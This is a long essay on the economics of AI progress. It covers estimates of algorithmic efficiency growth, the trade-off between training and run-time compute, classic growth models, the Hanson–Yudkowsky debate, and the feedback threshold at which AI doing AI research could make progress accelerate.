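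The formula also treats higher quality as more ordinary copies, as many models do with speed, so λ discounts it too in the research equation. With λ at 0.5, a system worth 89 copies speeds up discovery only 9.4-fold. But a single strong researcher doesn't have to co-ordinate with colleagues and can't duplicate their work. How much this matters depends on whether the estimate of γ already allowed for the waste among many copies, and on whether there are abilities that no number of copies can supply.

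### Paying for thought in advance or as needed

A practical choice underlies γ. A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question, by reasoning at greater length or making several attempts. The developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so the cheaper option depends on how much work the model will do.

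Suppose that training a model costs 1 unit, that running it over its useful life costs 100, and that using ten times the training compute cuts the running compute needed for the same work by a factor of ten. Training and running the larger model then cost 10 each, so the total falls from 101 to 20. If running the original model had cost only 1 unit, the larger model would have raised the total from 2 to 10.1. More generally, if ten times the training compute cuts running compute by a factor of 10^e, the cheapest plan spends e times as much on training as on running. For the range of 1 to 2 for e, that means spending one to two times as much on training as on running. A rule like this can hold only over a limited range, since a weak model may never solve some problems however long it runs.

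The reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 show how much a model can gain from more running time. Ho and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length, scores 2.16 on their original scale. They put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest model at the time, at 2.09. GPT-4.5 answers without such reasoning. A later small reasoning model, o3-mini, reached 2.29. Every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

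Ho and colleagues also found that the frontier's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year (about 8 to 16 ECI points). They link this change to reasoning models, but their best estimate of its date is April 2024, several months before the first of those models came out. Their method also detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

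These comparisons do not isolate the effect of longer thinking, because developers also gave reasoning models additional training to use the extra time well. Ho and colleagues classify the change as an improvement in methods. An older model given the same time to think would have gained less.

More recent models show the exchange running the other way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the current record holder, belongs to a class of models called Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic staff told one early tester that the architecture is nothing special and that the Mythos name marks the company's largest model. That tester's company scored Fable 5 at 91 out of 100 on its own test of senior engineering work, against 63 for Claude Opus 4.8, a smaller model. An "effort" setting controls how much computing a model spends on a task, and Anthropic's guidance,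 which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is that Fable 5 at low or medium effort often beats earlier models at extra-high effort. Anthropic charges twice as much per word for Fable 5 as for Opus, so the larger model can be cheaper to use if it needs less than half as many words. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, though, and the models may differ in training data and methods as well as in size.

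Longer reasoning also makes C and K harder to separate. Ho and colleagues caution that test scores depend on how much computing a model may use to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, scored 2.22 on their scale, while the newer and larger Claude Opus 4, allowed 16,000, scored 2.26. A reasoning model's ECI score therefore partly reflects the computing it uses at run time. A laboratory that uses this score for C and also includes the run-time computing in K will count that computing twice and overestimate its labour.

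## A redesigned mind: how far better software goes

Developers can also improve a model without adding hardware, by changing its design, its training or the data it learns from. Researchers cannot measure the effect of these changes directly, so they estimate how much of a gain in capability the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to software. Economists measure productivity similarly, by subtracting the contributions of labour and machines from the growth of output. In both cases, the remainder also includes every error in the other figures.

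For AI, the remainder is growth in algorithmic efficiency, A. Multiplying A by training compute gives effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. If A rises sixfold in a year and a developer also uses four times as much compute, matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 24 times last year's compute.

In practice, researchers have to infer the growth of A from the results, and their estimate depends on how much they think extra compute contributes. Suppose that the best ECI score rises by 15 points in a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses for notable models. If ten times the compute adds 9 points, as it does within the Llama families, the extra compute explains 5.5 of the 15. Getting the other 9.5 from compute would have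 taken a further 11-fold increase, so A has risen about 11-fold. But if ten times the compute adds 15 points, the steeper slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, compute explains 9.2 points and A has risen only about 2.4-fold.

Another method avoids the slope by tracking the compute needed to reach one fixed level of capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Over short periods this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, A would grow 244 million-fold in a year.

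### Estimates from 2 to 60 times a year

Anson Ho and others estimated in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that A grew about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, looking only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training together.

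The figures rise from 3 to 10 partly because the last one includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful system. The most important of these stages is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers rarely publish how much compute post-training takes, so Ho's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation.

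Statistical choices matter at least as much. The 2025 paper's estimate was sixfold with its main method, tenfold with direct comparisons between models and twentyfold with an ordinary regression. The 2024 estimate relied on the false assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

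The highest figures instead measure the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, Aaron Scher found that this compute fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catching up is easiest when the first model to reach a given level of capability used more compute than it needed. One objection, raised when the post was discussed on LessWrong, a forum for AI and rationality, was that two such models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result, and that without them Scher's method would give roughly the earlier rates.

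| Estimate | Training covered | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | pretraining | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6 | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | mostly pretraining | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho, 2026, best guess | all training | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, except in the last two rows, which give 80 per cent intervals. They overlap too much for the central figures to show a speed-up over time, but they make it hard to believe that software hasn't improved. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that such different methods would all yield several-fold annual gains by coincidence. The choice of estimate matters later, because faster growth in A also raises the estimated return to research.

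Companies know how much compute they used, while outsiders have to guess. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overstated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they credited hardware with gains that came from software, and their figures for A are too low. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, also ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent acceleration.

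Kaplan's statement describes a change from the previous decade. Between 2012 and 2023, A rose about 22,000-fold by the 2024 estimate, while training compute rose about ten million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software supplied 38 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, software's share is 44 per cent when A triples every year and 62 per cent when A rises tenfold. So software "dominates" across the industry as a whole only on the higher estimates, though it could do so on any of them at a company whose training runs have grown more slowly.

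### Designs that pay off only on large machines

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers began to replace in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, the total stayed below 100.

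They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the gap widens with compute. The 7.9-fold advantage at around 10^15 operations grew to about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and got the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
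|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better split of compute between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. Both help more on larger machines. A large part of the measured progress after 2017 may therefore have come from running one invention on more and more hardware, which doesn't require a steady supply of new ideas.

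The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. A developer might build a bigger model every year using the same design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. The model's efficiency would appear to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it would always be twice as efficient as the ordinary one.

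If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Yudkowsky's curves for hardware and design are not separate, because a better design steepens the curve for hardware. An extreme case shows how redesign could then stall:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability in units of effective compute, T is training compute, and A is the quality of the design. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A to 1,000 adds nothing more, because there is too little compute for the better design to matter. If T then doubles to 200, C quadruples to 40,000. Efficiency, measured as C divided by T, doubles from 100 to 200 even though the design hasn't changed. Once A passes T, the elasticity of C with respect to design drops from 1 to 0, while the elasticity with respect to compute rises from 1 to 2.

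Real designs behave more smoothly than this. The evidence for scale-dependence also comes from small experiments. None used more than about 10^18 operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so the curves are extrapolated some five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and its rate of 2.1 times a year is well below recent estimates. Most importantly, Ho points out that capabilities kept rising through 2025 while training compute grew little. In the extreme case, this could happen only if designs still lagged behind the hardware. Scale-dependence therefore explains progress in the decade to 2023 better than progress since then.

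It may still slow the search for better designs. An idea that helps only at large scale looks useless in a small experiment. Many other ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5.

### Better schooling or a better mind?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the usual accounts leave out training data. Forecasters split progress into compute and algorithms, so they count any benefit from better data as algorithmic progress. In his best example, Qwen3, an open model from 2025, performs far better than Llama 2, an open model from 2023, despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes many more worked problems in mathematics and code. He compares Qwen3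 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth.

Millidge says he is arguing from experience, not detailed evidence. He proposes a direct test: train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data with the same compute. Existing measurements support a smaller effect, at least for ordinary web text. In one comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though a factor of 10 was claimed for the best new one.

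Text written by other models can do more. DistilBERT, an early model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. This saves compute for anyone who already has the larger model, but it does less to advance the frontier, because someone has to train the larger model first. Some studies of A tried to exclude models trained this way and still found rapid progress, so Ho doubts that data can explain everything.

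If Millidge is right, much of the growth in A resembles giving the same mind a better education, rather than the redesign Yudkowsky had in mind. The growth may also exaggerate progress, because developers choose data to suit the abilities that tests measure. Data quality in general has no obvious ceiling, but each new skill costs money. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay, each skill takes example work from at least hundreds of human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this kind of limit would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

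Changes in training method are easier to tell apart from the rest, because pretraining loss does not reflect later stages of training. Kaplan compared the two. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
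| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 9 to 15 points, so gaining 22 points that way would have taken roughly 30 to 280 times as much compute. Better software doesn't account for the whole gain, since reasoning models like o3 also use more compute. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, improved on GPT-4o by less than half as many points as o3 did.

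Pretraining still matters despite new training methods. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 and reports losses below 0.8 for recent models. Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, because it can only strengthen a correct solution that the model sometimes finds. Millidge thinks it started to work well partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. Nobody has shown how far better training methods can improve a model, but a weak starting model limits the gains.

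Tuning has the lowest ceilings. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla results of 2022 showed that the amount of training text should grow in step with model size, and correcting the mistake produced the factor of 3.7 in the breakdown above. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as a single correction to settings that were otherwise close to optimal, and developers cannot make it again. The low-level code that runs calculations on a chip also has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that if it already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfect code could only double the speed. Strictly speaking, this gain does not raise A, because the model needs as many operations as before and the chip just performs them faster.

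An AI that does research may well start with this kind of work, because it is easy to check whether code runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that fade as one component nears its limit. As in Amdahl's law, if two necessary processes each use half of the compute, making one a thousand times as efficient lowers the total by just under half.

### Few large insights or many small ones

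In 2008 Hanson thought architecture had mattered only modestly, and that AI would advance through many small tools and a large stock of knowledge. He spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into design to matter far more. He also argued that evolution can only adjust designs that already work, so the first brain able to build a technological civilisation is unlikely to be anywhere near the best possible one.

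On architecture, the record since then looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gain in efficiency up to 2023, and that most other changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. But that result applies to the amount of computation used in 2023. At about 10^16 operations, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms yields a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to ten years of better hardware. Hanson's "modestly" fairly described what better design could do on small machines. The Transformer did not produce a sudden takeoff either. Its inventors published it, competitors adopted it, and its full value emerged over years of spending on hardware.

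Hanson was also largely right about knowledge, though not about how machines would get it. Language models learned most of what they know from text, using a general method not designed around particular facts. More recently, AI companies have paid experts to write out their reasoning in one field after another, at a cost Millidge puts in the billions of dollars. He compares this to the era of expert systems, hand-built programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as Cyc. This kind of progress comes in many small pieces, as Hanson expected.

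Yudkowsky's claim that there is a lot of room for better designs has held up well. In image recognition, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, and language models improved even faster. A comparison with people suggests that much more improvement is possible. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. This somewhat overstates people's advantage, since they also learn from sight and touch, start with a brain shaped by evolution, and end up knowing far fewer facts. Still, the human brain shows that a mind can learn to reason from much less text. The same essay doubts that models have become much better at learning from less text in the past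 few years.

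## How economists model better products and new ideas

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that a larger or redesigned mind is an improved product, and that economists already model product improvement. Most of their models are based on three that appeared between 1989 and 1995. Whether these models suit AI depends on what a better product does in them after its invention.

### More kinds of product

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) starts from the fact that any number of factories can use the same design at once, while two factories cannot share a lathe that way. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. It could double its output by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, with no more design work. If it had also doubled its design time to 20,000 hours and come up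 with a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have tripled the storage it produced.

In Romer's model, A is the number of designs for different kinds of machine, and manufacturers use all of them. Each kind has diminishing returns of its own, so a workshop with ten lathes may gain more from its first drill than from an eleventh lathe. New kinds of machine therefore raise output even if the total amount of machinery stays the same. If labour accounts for two thirds of the value of output, doubling the number of kinds raises output by 59 per cent. New designs appear at the rate

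Ȧ = δHA

where H is the human capital in research, roughly the number of trained researchers. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δH. A constant research staff thus produces constant percentage growth for ever, and doubling the staff doubles the growth rate. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of the model. He defended it on the ground that recent history gave no evidence of research opportunities drying up.

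### Better versions of the same product

Romer's new machines never make old ones obsolete, but firms spend most of their research money on improving things that already exist. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, cite a survey in which firms devoted 59 per cent of it to product improvement, 28 per cent to new products and 13 per cent to new processes. In their own model, every product has a ladder of possible qualities, and each innovation multiplies the product's quality by a fixed factor m. After j innovations its quality is m^j. Firms race to take the next step, and their chance of success in any short period is proportional to the labour they put in. If each product improves ι times a year on average, the economy's growth rate is

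g = ι ln m

Suppose that each step raises quality by 25 per cent and takes five years on average, so m = 1.25 and ι = 0.2. A product's quality rises from 1 to 1.25, then 1.56, then 1.95, and reaches 9.3 after ten steps. Growth averages about 4.5 per cent a year. With a constant research staff, the tenth step takes no longer on average than the first, although it adds more than seven times as much quality.

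Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a similar model at about the same time, in which a single innovation improves every product in the economy. In both models, each innovator takes over the profits of the previous one. Market leaders in Grossman and Helpman's model do no research, because the next improvement would mostly replace profit they already have, while an outsider would gain a whole new stream of profit. The leader's extra profit would be 1/m as large as the outsider's, or 80 per cent in the example. The model also gives an outsider the same chance of success per worker as the firm behind the last breakthrough, so being ahead doesn't help a firm make the next breakthrough. Grossman and Helpman mention a more complicated version in which past successes can make further research cheaper for leaders.

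### Ideas that get harder to find

In all these models, more researchers mean faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial countries contradicts this. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year for about 150 years, according to Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, while the resources devoted to innovation have grown exponentially. His solution was to add idea difficulty, β. With λ set to 1 for simplicity, the equation becomes

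Ȧ = δRA^(1−β)

Setting β to 0 gives Romer's equation, and the quality-ladder model also behaves as if β were 0. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers, but not enough to keep the growth rate constant. When β is above 1, past discoveries make new ones harder to find even in absolute terms.

Suppose that each step on the quality ladder now takes 10 per cent more research than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.43, and that the research staff stays the same size.

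| Steps taken | Quality | Years, if every step takes the same research | Years, if each step takes 10 per cent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 15 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 87 | 100 | 286 |

To keep taking a step every five years, the staff would have to grow by 10 per cent per step, or about 1.9 per cent a year. In the long run, technology grows 1/β times as fast as the research workforce, so a subsidy that moves people into research can raise incomes permanently but speeds up growth only temporarily. If the research workforce stops growing, exponential growth cannot continue.

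Several economists disliked that conclusion. To explain steady growth another way, they proposed that the number of products rises in proportion to the population, so each product keeps the same number of researchers. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this works only if the proportion is exact and β is 0 within each product line. If products multiply more slowly than people, a growing population makes growth accelerate again. If they multiply faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.

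### Where the better product goes

In Grossman and Helpman's model, consumers use the improved products. The same equations can also describe manufacturers using them as components. Under either reading, research doesn't use them, and a unit of research takes the same amount of labour however much products have improved. In Romer's model, manufacturers rent the new machines, while research uses only trained people and existing knowledge. Romer called this an extreme assumption and made it mainly to keep the algebra manageable.

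In Romer's model, researchers benefit from new products only by learning from them. A patent on a widget stops other firms from selling it, but their engineers can still study it and use what they learn to design something else. Romer treats a college-educated engineer today as having the same human capital as one a hundred years ago. The modern engineer invents more because there are more existing designs to learn from, but in the model new designs don't add researchers or make them better thinkers.

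Better products can draw people away from research. New machines make trained workers more productive in manufacturing. Romer notes that if research did not become more productive at the same pace, workers would leave it and growth would slow.

An AI that can do research is different because improving it increases R, the research effort. The three basic models lack this link, but economists can add it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many later models and separates two effects. Capital can "self-replicate" when AI produces goods and "self-improve" when AI produces knowledge. Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint therefore applies to the standard models of product improvement but not to everything economists have written since.

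### Products that already help their makers

Some ordinary products also help their makers improve them. A compiler is a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and many compilers can translate their own code. If a new version produces code that runs 20 per cent faster, its makers can use it to compile itself and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler produces the same output as before, so repeating the process gains nothing, and somebody has to think of the next improvement. A faster compiler also saves programmers only the time they spend waiting for it. If they wait for a tenth of their day, a compiler that worked instantly would raise their output by only 11 per cent.

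Machine tools, such as lathes, have a stronger feedback loop. They cut metal parts, including parts for other machine tools, so a more accurate lathe can help make an even more accurate one. Machine tools can increase both the number and the quality of machine tools, but they don't design the new ones.

Engineers use computers to lay out and test new chips, so better chips help to design better chips. In 2008, people disagreed about how much they help. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson says that Yudkowsky called it a myth that chip developers need the latest chips to keep up their pace, and that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree.

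We can include such help in Jones's equation. Suppose that doubling the quality of a tool makes the people who improve it 10 per cent more productive. This multiplies their effort by A^0.14, which has the same effect as lowering β by 0.14. If β would otherwise be 0.5, it falls to 0.36. With a constant staff, each doubling then takes 1.28 times as long as the last, instead of 1.41 times, so progress still slows, but more gently. Progress would speed up only if the help outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

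The best-known measurement of that difficulty comes from computer chips. Moore's Law is the doubling of the density of components on a chip about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that this doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study. At that rate, productivity halves every ten years. Companies kept density doubling by continually expanding their research.

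Jones's 2019 article gives the corresponding values of β as about 1/4 for chips, 1 for individual firms and 3 for the whole economy. A β of 1/4 means each doubling of density takes about 19 per cent more research than the one before. Chip designers had better computers every few years, so this figure already includes the effect of whatever help those computers gave. Without that help, the research needed for each doubling would have risen faster.

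The chip industry therefore supports Hanson in one respect. Its product helped its own makers and improved extremely quickly for decades, yet progress did not accelerate by itself. But the industry had to increase human research eighteenfold, and chips could not do that research themselves. Its history cannot show what would have happened if chips had been able to do it.

### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson asked about self-improving tools in November 2008, just before the main debate. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Aid can run in loops, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the loops are short and the help is strong, a whole set of tools may improve quickly. Hanson thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually die down soon, and that at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change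 the world economy's growth rate.

He then asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a proposal from a company called UberTool. The company would spend millions on tools that improve one another, and use each version to help its own developers build the next. It would sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements secret until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

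The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. His team spent years trying to build them, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should succeed where UberTool would fail.

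In a comment on 16 November, Yudkowsky answered "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work or changes the competitor's structure. He thought this, along with the advantage that builds up from earlier gains, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

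Engelbart's story is better evidence about who benefits from improvement than about how fast improvement can go. Other people developed his inventions into the products that offices use today, much as the leader on the quality ladder soon loses its place to outsiders. This is a good reason to doubt that one company could keep a growing lead, at least if its rivals can see and copy its work. It is weaker evidence about whether the whole field would accelerate, because the mouse and hypertext made information easier to handle but Engelbart's staff still had to work out what to build. In the extended version of Jones's equation, recursivity is the exponent that was 0.14 in the example. It was apparently small for Engelbart's tools, but we can't infer from that how large it would be for an AI that can do the thinking.

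### Which omissions mislead

In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson defended simple economic models by comparing them with those in physics. Physicists assume point masses and frictionless surfaces by default. Economists similarly assume that people are identical, selfish and immortal, know everything and make no mistakes. They add death, ignorance or altruism when a problem requires them, and Hanson thinks the skill lies in recognizing when it does.

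Hanson found Yudkowsky's complaint odd, since critics usually accuse economists of putting too little humanity into their models. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human". If a result does not depend on a peculiarly human trait, it should hold for both. He suggested that models could capture AIs better by including their potential to copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. AIs might also trade parts of their minds, or reveal how their minds work to show that they are honest.

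Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing in the comments that AIs are more like economic agents than humans are, apart from expanding and redesigning their own minds. For questions about trade or contracts, economists' simplified model of an agent may fit AI better than it fits people.

A model's inability to tell the two apart matters more for questions about growth. Leaving something out does little harm if it stays constant. Human brains hardly changed during the period covered by growth statistics, so economists could safely leave them inside the constant δ, as Romer did when he treated engineers a century apart as equals. If researchers improve, δ is no longer constant. Hanson was right that a model of products can include parts of minds, but a part that makes a researcher more productive has to appear in the equation for research, and the basic models put improved products somewhere else.

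Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky relied on "unvetted" abstractions, meaning general concepts that had not proved useful on known cases. He thought Yudkowsky was predicting that an AI's capability could grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. He wrote that few growth economists or AI researchers would expect this, and that the usual historical comparisons do not suggest it. Yudkowsky answered that the figure sounded wrong. He expected an AI to need some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed nanotechnology. He also wanted to count the origins of life and of human minds among the historical comparisons, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept those two.

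Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that the vetting had covered only humans. In a 9 December post, he declined to trust "generalizations over only human experiences" when discussing a different kind of mind. The day before, he had pointed out that Hanson's 1998 model of machine workers also described an economy nobody had seen. He thought its assumptions were no better tested than those of Yudkowsky's own model, in which researchers run on the computers they improve. He added that if Hanson ruled out everything untested, there would be little left to discuss.

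The history of growth theory gives some support to both. Romer's model was rigorous and hugely influential, but within five years Jones used ordinary economic data to show that one of its exponents was wrong. This is the kind of check Hanson wanted, and a model that has not been through it deserves less confidence. But the data can't test the effect of changes in the human brain's ability, because that ability didn't vary while people were collecting them.

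β should carry over to AI better than λ or δ, because it partly reflects how quickly a field runs out of easy discoveries, which should not depend much on who is looking. But if one problem takes people ten times as long as another, the ratio may be different for AI. λ reflects how well people work in parallel and δ reflects how able they are, so their values for human researchers are a poor guide to AI. Past data are least useful for estimating how much a better product adds to research effort once the product can do the research itself.

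## When the product does the research that improves it

In Jones's equation, Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β), research effort, R, is set outside the model. When software can do research, improving the software, A, also raises R. Cunningham and colleagues split this effect into two steps. Better software makes a model more capable for the same training compute, and more capable models add more research effort. The elasticity of the first step, ε_C, is the percentage rise in capability when A rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of the second, ε_R, is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1 per cent.

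Suppose that A rises by 1 per cent while human staff and hardware stay the same. In the original equation, this changes Ȧ by 1 − β per cent. Now capability also rises by ε_C per cent, which raises research effort by ε_R × ε_C per cent and Ȧ by λ times as much. For self-sustaining acceleration, the two effects together must raise Ȧ by more than 1 per cent:

1 − β + λ ε_R ε_C > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ ε_R ε_C > β, and dividing by β gives

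(λ/β) × ε_R × ε_C > 1

The three factors are the return to research, r, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to software. Multiplying them gives the share of the growing difficulty of research that the feedback offsets. If that share is 0.6 and β = 1, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter instead of a half. The growth rate still falls toward zero, but more slowly. At a share of 1, the feedback cancels the growing difficulty and growth is exponential. Above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating for as long as the share stays above 1. It may not, since any of the three elasticities can change as AI improves.

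Feedback can greatly speed up progress without reaching the threshold. If the human workforce keeps growing at a steady rate, a product of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate of A, and a product of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. A company may therefore see a large acceleration that would fade if it stopped hiring.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same threshold by asking whether a small improvement grows or shrinks from one generation of AI to the next. The answer depends on a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. For Jones's equation, this number equals the product of the three factors. In the simplest version of the model, adding staff or computers speeds up progress but doesn't change this number.

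Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none would pass it alone. If each of two laboratories has a product of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's, the product for the pair is 1.1. A whole field could therefore accelerate without any one company getting far ahead of the others. This fits Hanson's view of Engelbart, whose inventions mostly helped other people.

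If AI does all the research and each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce on the same hardware, then ε_R × ε_C equals 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two cases. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling it allows twice as many copies, and the assumption about the workforce holds. If A measures training efficiency, doubling it produces better researchers, and nobody knows whether they do as much as exactly twice as many of the old ones. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the first case a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

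### A few rounds of the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the fully automated case with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, all the AI researchers are equally good, and better software lets the same hardware run more of them. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers can work on it.

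Suppose one AI researcher needs a month for the first doubling, and each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If r is 0.7, each doubling requires 2.7 times as much research as the one before, so the second takes two researchers 1.35 months and the third takes four researchers 1.8 months. If r is 1, each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before, so every doubling takes a month. If r is 1.3, each doubling requires only 1.7 times as much, so two researchers finish the second in 0.85 months.

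| Doublings completed | AI researchers | Months, r = 0.7 | Months, r = 1 | Months, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
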